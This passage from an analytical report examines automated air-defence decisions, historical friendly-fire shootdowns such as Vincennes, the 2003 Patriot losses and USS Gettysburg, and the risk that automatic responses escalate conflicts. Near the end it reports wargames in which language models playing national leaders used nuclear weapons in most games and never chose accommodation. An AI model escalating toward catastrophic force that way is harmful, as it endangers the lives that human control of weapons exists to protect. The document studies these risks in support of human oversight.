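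The article takes this to mean defences accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without a human. Gainey's quoted words are narrower, because software can select an interceptor and still wait for approval to launch it. He also emphasised adding sensors, intelligence and people more than autonomous weapons. His remarks show what a senior commander wants but give no evidence that current systems can identify targets well enough.

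A Dutch test in late September 2026 came close to the process Gainey described. Intelic, an Amsterdam software company with a €30 million contract to upgrade Dutch air defences, held the test at a disused airbase by the North Sea. According to Military Times, its Nexus software combined other companies' radars, sensors and cameras to identify a mock attacker. A reconnaissance drone then checked the target with image recognition. A person made the final decision to launch an AI-guided interceptor drone, which intercepted the target. Maurits Korthals Altes, Intelic's chief executive, said the process could be fully autonomous.

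The test shows that the parts can work together. It is weak evidence for removing the person, because a mock attack at a disused airbase is a poor measure of how often the software would choose a friendly drone as a target in a crowded sky.

Anika Kempter, an engineer at Intelic, said that replacing human communication with autonomous systems saves minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. Ukrainian units sometimes still pass on decisions by phone or chat app. Automation could remove much of this delay while a person still approved the launch, since pressing a button takes a second or two. The case for also removing approval is strongest when only those last few seconds remain, or when many targets arrive at once.

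### How far people can undo each response

A commander can automate some countermeasures and keep others under human approval. According to Defense One, the U.S. Marine Corps' vehicle-mounted MADIS can jam a drone or fire at it with a Stinger missile or a 30 mm gun. Its commander could, for instance, allow automatic jamming but require approval for the missile and the gun. A commander might separate them this way because some mistakes are much easier to reverse than others.

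| Response | What people can still stop | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The alarm, at any time | Lost time and attention |
| Jamming | The transmission, at any time | A crash or a change of course it has already caused |
| Interceptor | In some systems, the missile in flight | The destruction of the target, and damage from debris |
| Strike on the launch site | At most, the weapon before impact | Deaths on the ground and the other side's reaction |

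Even an alert carries a risk, since crews who hear too many false ones may stop responding. The effects of jamming are hard to judge because a drone that loses its control link may fall on a house or fly on in a new direction, and the jammer may also disrupt friendly radios. Jamming does not affect the control link of a drone guided through a fibre-optic cable, which is why Ukraine wants turrets such as Khyzhak. If the target is a manned aircraft, a mistake becomes fatal when the response is an interceptor. A Patriot crew may have a few seconds to abort the missile, but no one can stop rounds already fired from a gun.

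Destroying the launch site is a different decision from self-protection because it does not stop the rocket already in the air. The 16 seconds that justify an automatic interceptor therefore do not justify an automatic strike. A commander may need to act quickly, before the launcher fires again or drives away, but will often have minutes to decide.

A strike on the launcher also requires more information than an interception. Defenders need to know where a rocket is going to stop it, but to hit the launcher they must work out where the rocket came from. At a distance of 20 km, a one-degree error in its direction shifts the estimated launch point by about 350 metres. Even a perfect estimate does not show who is there now, as the launch crew may have left while civilians remain.

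The strike lands on territory that another side controls, perhaps in a country that did not order the attack. Montgomery warns that even an accidental shot from a U.S. warship in disputed waters could look to China like an attack on its sovereignty. A missile that hits a launch site on land would be much harder to explain as self-defence and could widen the conflict. Software can calculate the launch point and prepare the strike, but the order should come from a commander with authority to attack that territory.

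## What has gone wrong when air defences misidentified a target?

Crews operating some of the most advanced air defence systems of their time have shot down an airliner and their own side's fighters. The inquiries that followed are the best public record of how people and automation fail together. They are weak evidence of how a trained classifier might fail, because their published findings do not attribute any of these accidents to a learned model, but they are much better evidence of what a crew does with an imperfect display, very little time and a strong expectation of attack.

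### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian territorial waters, when an aircraft appeared on its radar. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, a year earlier. Radar operators mistook the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after it appeared on the screen. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft, which was Iran Air passenger flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

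The official investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that the ship's Aegis system had supplied accurate data, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending as it approached the ship, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn and colleagues also say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding's account supports only the claim that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, which would not by itself identify it as an airliner.

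The Navy and Congress explained the false report as "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to the attack they expect. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the mid-1970s for an indicator that would show this. Some of the crew may also have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

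Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later identified another possible cause. The Vincennes had given the airliner track number 4474, while USS Sides, a ship operating with it, had entered number 4131. Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to 4131 and then matched 4474 to a U.S. Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number.

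The ship's captain, Will Rogers III, could have held fire, and anyone who compared two altitude readings for the right track had grounds to challenge the report. The tactical officer responsible for directing the ship's weapons was badly placed to do so. According to a Newsweek investigation that Ding cites, he was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

The official investigations named human error as the main cause. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page Fogarty report and none to RCA. He adds that military operators usually staff such boards and tend to avoid examining system design, which is a reason for caution about any official finding that the crew was at fault.

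### The Patriot losses, 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a U.S. Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and that the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. According to Ding, testers had already found that Patriot could confuse aircraft with anti-radar missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training.

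It is unclear how much the Patriot crew did to cause the launch that shot down the Tornado. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, which would mean the crew failed to stop a mistaken launch. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. If that happened here, the crew approved the mistake. Either account is consistent with the crew having a minute to decide.

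Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. This led the pilot to mistake the battery for an enemy missile system, and he destroyed it with a missile. There were no casualties. Ding writes that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

After the Tornado loss, the Army tried to put people firmly in control by having crews leave the launchers on standby while automatic mode kept running. About a week after the F-16 incident, a battalion's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such a "ghost track". The battalion's tactical director ordered the crews to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning prepare to fire. Because the computer was still in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers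 reconnected, although nobody had decided to launch a missile. The missile hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". The equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, a problem already seen in training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a thorough fix. It recommended giving operators more control over firing decisions.

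Published error rates for Patriot in this war depend on which incidents are counted. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25%, but includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. Breaking Defense counts 11 launches, two of which hit allied aircraft, or 18%.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at an airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran admitted responsibility after three days of denials.

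In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a series of human errors. The crew had moved their mobile missile system and had not realigned it properly with north, so the directions on their display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An aircraft leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be flying towards the city. The operator reported the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute later he fired without the permission his orders required.

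On this account, the radar detected a real aircraft and the software processed the echoes as designed, but an incorrect setting made the display show the wrong course. A second crew member could have caught the error by checking the display against a landmark or a known flight path. The coordination centre could have refused permission if it had received the message. Senior officials could have prevented the situation by closing the airspace to airliners that night.

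The evidence on Iran's shootdown is thinner than for the American cases. A Canadian government team reported in June 2021 that it had found no sign of a premeditated attack, but that Iran's explanation left important questions unanswered. Iran was also investigating its own forces, although so was the U.S. Navy in its inquiries.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for defending the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group from air attack in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were firing drones and missiles at American ships. The cruiser had rejoined the carrier only three days earlier. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had operated with the group on just seven of the previous 45 days, and that its crew took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on 21 December.

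Several of the systems for locating friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Link 16 data network was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends aircraft a coded query, failed repeatedly. The Houthis also responded sooner than expected, so commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

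As the jets returned, a new shift took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble too. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. Two Super Hornet fighters still in the air appeared as "unknown". The team "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to the Navy's report, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

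Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. universal time, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two Super Hornets. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship had also targeted a third but did not fire at it.

The strike group's first sign of trouble came when its legal adviser noticed friendly markings on a track previously labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Seck, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An immediate order might have prevented the second shot if the crew had heard it, but TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

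The investigation held the captain responsible. It found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, including "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly (quoted in The Washington Times). Task & Purpose reports that the investigation also found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the engagement. The Navy relieved the captain about a month after the incident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed because he had not assessed the total risk building up in the strike group.

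Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article on a veterans' blog, says that an operator on the ship recognised one of the jets from its radar emissions and reported it by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system. If so, the captain did not get a warning that the operator could have spoken aloud. The official accounts do not mention this, so it needs confirmation.

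U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means crew members speaking up when they think a decision is wrong. That summary does not mention software, but Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem came from an Aegis software fault found across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

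### Three American F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the aircraft by mistake. A country's air defences include fighters as well as ground-launched missiles, though many readers would take the phrase to mean only the missiles.

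A day later, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited unnamed sources who said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, called that claim uncorroborated. He also reported that Iranian pilots said on state television in June that their low-level raid on a base in Kuwait had caused the confusion, a claim that serves Iranian propaganda whether or not it is true.

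If a fighter did fire, the error is hard to explain, because the engagement seems to have taken place within visual range. A later TWZ article called this "bizarre". A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by eye, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

No inquiry findings are public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three losses only as friendly fire. Soon after the incident, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked it to the debate over fully automated weapons. There is no public evidence that AI helped to identify the aircraft or fire at them. If a pilot shot them down at close range, the case may be more relevant to training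 and coordination between allies than to AI.

### Whose error was it?

Inquiries often end with a list of failures, which makes it hard to tell what better software could have changed. The table separates errors the automation introduced, errors the system did not catch that came from people or circumstances, and mistakes people made although correct information was available. It leaves out Kuwait because the cause is unknown.

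| Case | Automation caused | Automation failed to prevent | People erred against correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Possibly a reassigned track number | Misreading of the altitude trend | Crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending |
| Tornado, 2003 | An aircraft classified as a missile | Loss of the friendly reply | Not established |
| F-16 and Patriot, 2003 | A radar lock on a friendly aircraft | The pilot's attack on the battery | Not established |
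| F/A-18, 2003 | A false missile track, then an unintended launch | A misunderstood order | Not established |
| Flight 752 | Nothing reported | Use of a wrong north setting | Operator fired without permission |
| Gettysburg | A fault in friendly identification | Crew's ignorance of that fault | Captain fired despite signs that the jets were friendly |

The Vincennes case is hard to classify as human or software error. If Dotterway's reconstruction is right, some of the crew correctly read the altitude of track 4474, but the system had assigned that number to another aircraft. The error that the inquiry treated as human would then be partly a software error. If the crew instead misread the airliner's own track, the data were correct and the error was human. The crew's spoken reports would have been the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires a second-by-second record of what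 each operator's screen showed.

The table also shows the limits of "automation bias" as an explanation. It fits the Patriot crews well, since they had learned to trust the system. The Vincennes crew did almost the opposite if they believed their own account of the aircraft over the altitude Aegis gave. On the Gettysburg, people trusted that Link 16 and IFF were working, so a missing friendly label seemed like evidence of an enemy. That was also automation bias, but it came from missing information rather than a false alarm.

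### Training and organisation

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have almost the same manual and automatic modes, but the Army and the Navy used those modes very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot crews. Critics said the crews' training relied on rote drills instead of judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to question the system. According to Kahn and colleagues, operators became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures, and that preferring human judgement does not remove the risk.

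The Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet in December 2024, a month after their brief appeared, which supports the second conclusion. The shootdown also suggests that being sceptical of a machine does not make a crew cautious about firing. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and recommends having aircraft look at an unidentified contact. But it also says that if time is short and there is no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy," so a crew could fire on an aircraft because an IFF set is broken.

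The comparison cannot show which service's approach is safer. Patriot batteries in 2003 operated on land with many allied aircraft overhead, while ships usually have more open space around them. Too few accidents have also occurred to separate the effect of training from that of location, enemy tactics or luck.

### Software built without its users

Ding's explanation for these accidents starts with how the software was developed years earlier. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements first and contractors then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators mostly see it near the end, when changes are expensive. Confusing displays may therefore remain when the system enters service, and developers may not learn how crews will really use it. Even when testing exposes a fault, it may be too late to redesign the part that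 causes it.

Three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the General Accounting Office, which audits government for Congress, reported on Aegis testing. Its auditors had done their interviews before the accident, so hindsight did not shape the answers. In the tests, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was about to begin when other aircraft left. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the Aegis software requirements in one meeting lasting a few hours.

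A Patriot failure in 1991 is an even clearer example, though it involved a missed target. The system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A small timing error had grown because the computer had run for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Better feedback from crews could have corrected that assumption.

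A good test of Ding's theory is whether an accident involved a fault that was known in advance and that better training could not have removed. The Tornado loss comes closest to meeting both conditions. Developers and testers knew that Patriot had trouble identifying aircraft, and Ding argues that even an experienced crew had too little time and information to override it. The F/A-18 loss fits less well, since the ghost track was, as Ding accepts, hard to foresee, and a tactical director who understood the launcher setting could have given a different order.

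The Gettysburg case again supports both explanations. The ship's software fault affected many ships, and no captain could have repaired it. But the crew knew that IFF had been failing, and could have briefly warned the new operators at the change of shift not to treat a missing reply as meaningful.

The theory also does not easily explain why accidents happen when they do. If most military software came from the same process, so did the systems behind successful engagements. Ding offers one contrast, the planning software the U.S. Air Force used for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours during an airlift of more than 120,000 people. This is good evidence that close contact speeds up repairs, but weak evidence about air defence, because the software scheduled flights and did not have to identify hostile aircraft.

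### What Hawley's work adds

Hawley, an Army psychologist, warned that a badly trained crew in effect leaves Patriot fully automated. Breaking Defense quotes his description of a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. Operators there have to step in when the system fails, but have had little practice at the work it normally does for them.

This supports the emphasis on training, but Hawley also provides some of the best evidence for Ding's side. He told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. After the 2003 losses, the Army Research Laboratory began studying Patriot operators' discipline and alertness. It eventually examined 20 years of the system's history and warned against blaming operators too much. Hawley and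 his colleague Anna Mares traced the crews' apparent failings to earlier decisions by many people, from software engineers to trainers and unit commanders.

The two explanations therefore describe different points at which someone could have stopped the same sequence of events. Suppose software wrongly marks one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, and the crew catches half of these errors. One friendly aircraft in 2,000 is then at risk. Halving the software's error rate reduces this to one in 4,000, and so does training the crew to catch three-quarters of the errors. In practice, the two rates are not fully independent. A clearer display helps the crew catch errors, while a crew that sees very few errors may stop looking for them.

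More training is probably the faster remedy for a system already in service, provided the crew has some independent evidence to use. It would have helped the Patriot battalion that misunderstood its launchers, but would have done much less for a crew that had one minute to decide, a false classification and no friendly identification reply.

### The engagements that nobody investigates

Inquiries follow disasters, but when an automatic system shoots down a real missile, there is seldom a public report on how the crew behaved, how close they came to stopping the system, or whether it chose the target for good reasons. The known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often automation fails.

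Even a complete count of launches may not give a precise error rate if the numbers are small. In 2003, two of 11 Patriot launches were wrong, which is compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%, by a standard 95% confidence calculation. Wrong launches could therefore be rare, or so common that the system should never have been switched on.

Counting accidents can also make the safer mode look worse. If crews approved 600 engagements by hand and six were mistakes, while a system carried out 40 automatically and two were mistakes, human approval would have three times as many accidents but an error rate of 1%, compared with 5% for automatic mode. In real operations, automatic mode could have the lower error rate, but the public record does not give enough figures to tell. A fair comparison would need to account for commanders being most likely to choose automatic mode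 in the heaviest raids, when any crew would make more mistakes.

Near misses are another gap in the public record. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman during operations to protect shipping from Iranian attack. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation, and friendly fire is only one possibility. An unnamed U.S. official quoted in *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (IBTimes UK, 2026) said that near misses from friendly fire were common in the Strait of Hormuz because aircraft fly close to the drones and missiles they are trying to stop. The public only learned about the third Super Hornet that the Gettysburg targeted because the ship had already hit another one.

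The record is also incomplete because when a crew or an automatic system correctly holds fire on an airliner, there is no wreckage to investigate. To find out whether people or machines make better decisions, a military would need to keep screen recordings and voice logs from routine shifts too, including every track that somebody considered shooting at but did not.

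## Could an automatic response start or widen a conflict?

In most recorded accidents, forces fired on their own side or an ally, so no hostile government had to decide whether to hit back. If an automatic system mistakenly destroyed an opponent's aircraft during a crisis, the mistake could cause escalation, meaning that the conflict becomes more intense or spreads.

### How one mistake could spread

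An automatic response could start or widen a conflict in four steps. First, a system reports an object that isn't there, or a real aircraft whose purpose is unclear. Second, the track meets the conditions of an automatic rule, and the system fires. Third, the other side assumes that a person ordered the shot. Fourth, its forces respond, under standing orders or automatic rules of their own, before the two governments have spoken.

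A person can break this chain by doubting the first report. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how the Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The system did not use machine learning, and the stakes were far higher than in air defence, but an automatic response to the same warning would have left Petrov no chance to question it.

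Explaining that software fired a shot may not stop an opponent from retaliating. In survey experiments by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), reported in *Algorithms and Influence*, American national security experts thought retaliation more deserved when an accident with a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops than when a similar accident involved only human operators. The opponent may also not believe the explanation. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects attackers to pass off deliberate AI-enabled attacks as an "accident" or "loss of control", which would make it hard to tell when such a claim is true.

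Escalation is fastest when both sides have automated their responses. Suppose two countries have each done so for self-defence. Country A's border battery fires at unidentified aircraft that cross the border, and country B's armed drones fire at any radar that guides a missile towards their group. One of B's drones loses satellite navigation and drifts across the border. A's battery fires five seconds later and destroys the drone ten seconds after that. A second drone, still over B's territory, launches a missile at A's radar, and half a minute later the missile kills three operators. Another of A's batteries then fires at the second drone. Less than a minute has passed, and an officer who phoned the defence ministry after the first launch may still be waiting for an answer.

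How far an exchange like this spreads depends on r, the average number of further automatic shots that each shot sets off:

expected total shots = 1 ÷ (1 − r), if r is below 1

One mistake leads to two shots on average if r is 0.5, and to ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or above, the expected number is limited only by the ammunition or by someone switching the systems off. When both sides' rules allow fire only at objects over their own territory, r is close to zero, because an interceptor that stays on its own side of the border gives the other side's system no target.

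Politics could raise r. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten the automatic rules on their borders to show toughness in negotiations. One violation then sets off a response that crosses another boundary, and leaders who want to loosen the rules look weak at home. This is a thought experiment with no data behind it. Kunertova describes a dangerous future that includes "flash wars", in which algorithms fight too fast for people to take part, but she considers it less likely than one in which the risks remain manageable.

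### Provoking a known rule

An opponent that knows a rule can trigger it on purpose. It could learn the rule by sending drones towards the border at different speeds and heights and noting which ones draw fire. A cheap rocket without a warhead would meet every condition of the illustrative rule for defending a base. The opponent could use such rockets to empty the launchers, find the radar, or film a shot over disputed land and present it as unprovoked.

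Keeping the rule secret makes this harder, but an opponent who doesn't know the rule may trigger it by accident. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, found that gaps in knowledge about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, though only once the two sides are already fighting below the nuclear level. Kunertova recommends keeping the inner workings of sensitive AI systems hidden. A government could do that and still announce the line beyond which it will shoot down unidentified drones. Opponents need to know where the line is to avoid crossing it, but not the system's speed limits or sensor settings.

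### What a small error rate means across many sites

Suppose an automatic rule wrongly fires at one in every 100,000 harmless tracks. A network of 100 sites that each handle 1,000 such tracks a day would average one wrongful engagement a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% in any given week.

| Wrongful engagements per harmless track | Expected across the 100 sites |
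|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One a day |
| 1 in 1 million | One every 10 days |
| 1 in 36.5 million | One a year |
| 1 in 365 million | One every 10 years |

Testing could hardly confirm the error rate in the last row. If testers see no errors in n tracks, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in n. They would need about 1.1 billion harmless tracks without a wrongful launch, which is 30 years of traffic for the whole network. Simulated tracks would be quicker to produce, but they may leave out the unusual cases that cause mistakes.

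Most wrongful engagements would not start a war, since many harmless tracks are birds, clutter or the defenders' own aircraft. If one in 100 hit an opponent's aircraft, and one in ten of those hits drew a military reply, the network would cause an exchange of fire about once every 1,000 days at a rate of one wrongful engagement a day. If commanders switched on the automatic mode only 1% of the time, and conditions during that time were typical, this would happen about once every 270 years. But they would probably switch it on in a crisis, when the opponent's aircraft are closest and its leaders are most ready to believe they are under attack.

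The errors may not be independent either, since identical systems can all fail at once. An opponent who sees ten launches along a border within a minute has good reason to think somebody coordinated them.

### The case that interception calms a crisis

An interception can also keep a conflict from growing. If a missile kills soldiers in their barracks, the public may demand retaliation, whereas if the defenders destroy it in the air, the government may have only debris to deal with. Refusing to automate therefore carries its own risk of escalation when a missile arrives too fast for anyone to approve the launch of an interceptor.

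The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, lists four dates in March 2026 on which NATO defences destroyed Iranian ballistic missiles. Some of the missiles were apparently heading for Incirlik, a Turkish air base where NATO personnel work, and there were no casualties on the ground. The interceptions fit the argument but can't prove it, because nobody knows how Turkey would have reacted to a hit. The Atlantic Council also doesn't say how much of each interception was automatic.

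Kunertova's study, which the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, is the best-known support for the opposing case. Kunertova first reviewed public documents and interviewed experts. Policy specialists and scholars then tested the resulting assumptions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington. Finally, she wrote scenarios of how military AI might develop over the next decade.

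The workshop participants considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by massed AI-enabled drones, and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. Diplomacy and electronic warfare tended to come first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers formed a second group. Participants saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics the most escalatory option, and unacceptable over NATO territory. Kunertova concludes that the choice of target, physical damage and casualties drive escalation, and that using AI in an attack does not by itself lower the nuclear threshold.

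The method works for collecting informed opinion but provides only weak evidence of cause. Kunertova's description does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group that discussed the same attack without AI. The participants were also choosing how NATO should answer a real attack, and were not asked how Russia would respond if a NATO system fired by mistake.

Kunertova adds that speed, autonomy and opacity can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. The two positions are compatible. If casualties drive escalation, the danger of an automatic system depends on how often it kills people nobody meant to kill, and a faulty rule could make such deaths frequent.

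*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes another reassuring argument, about nuclear weapons. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have strong reasons not to automate recklessly. The argument is less reassuring for air defence, where Phalanx and Patriot have had automatic modes for decades.

### What wargames have found

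In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, and the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

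None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all of the other three teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three recommendations to strike would come from exactly those three teams would be 1 in 35. In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

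The participants were Americans responding to a fictional opponent. No civilian leaders took part, and nobody played the other side. Lin-Greenberg varied what was shot down but not whether a person or a machine fired, so the results help to show which targets are safer for an automatic system to engage, but not whether automation makes the other side angrier. He also warns that repeated losses could bring a stronger response, and that forces may shoot at drones more readily if they expect no retaliation.

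Two real incidents fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that dealt more directly with automation. In the game, China fought the United States and its allies in a future conflict in which both sides had many autonomous systems. RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, and that players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had.

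The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the game move by move. Early on, Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. The conflict escalated later, mainly through the use of offensive forces. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. In the submarine campaign that followed, an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk, and China then shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

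In this account, the players escalated partly because they couldn't understand the AI's purpose and partly because attacking uncrewed vehicles seemed to risk little. The account describes no exchange that ended before a person could step in, so it gives little support to the fear of a flash war between air defences. It also covers only one game, and other players might have chosen differently.

In the newer games described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in about 75% of the games, and that opponents backed down from nuclear threats only 25% of the time. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*,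 no model ever chose accommodation or surrender.

These results concern models that choose a national strategy, which differ greatly from a rule that launches an interceptor. Even for nuclear crises, a critique in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that games between models reveal little about conflicts that people control. League and Dawson ran a similar game about a border dispute and wrote in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows why the models escalate.

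### Where the response lands

The drone teams in Lin-Greenberg's games responded to losing a drone by protesting or moving more forces into the area, but they did not start a war. A defender that shoots down a drone over its own territory, as allied forces did over the Baltic states in 2026, destroys a machine that was there without permission. The wreck usually falls where the defender can examine it and show it to others. If the shot was a mistake, the owner has lost equipment and can accept an apology.

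Nearly all of this is different for a strike on a launcher abroad, which may kill people in another country. The other side controls the evidence. Its radar operators see a missile coming towards them and must guess where it will land, and they may have automatic defences of their own.

The risk of escalation depends on the target and the type of response as well as the location. Automatically destroying a crewed aircraft over the defender's own territory may cause a worse crisis than jamming a drone just across the border. An interceptor that misses can also fly on into a neighbouring country. The lowest-risk rule would therefore allow automatic fire only at objects very unlikely to carry people, over the defender's own territory or open sea, with interceptors that destroy themselves before they reach a border.

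### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

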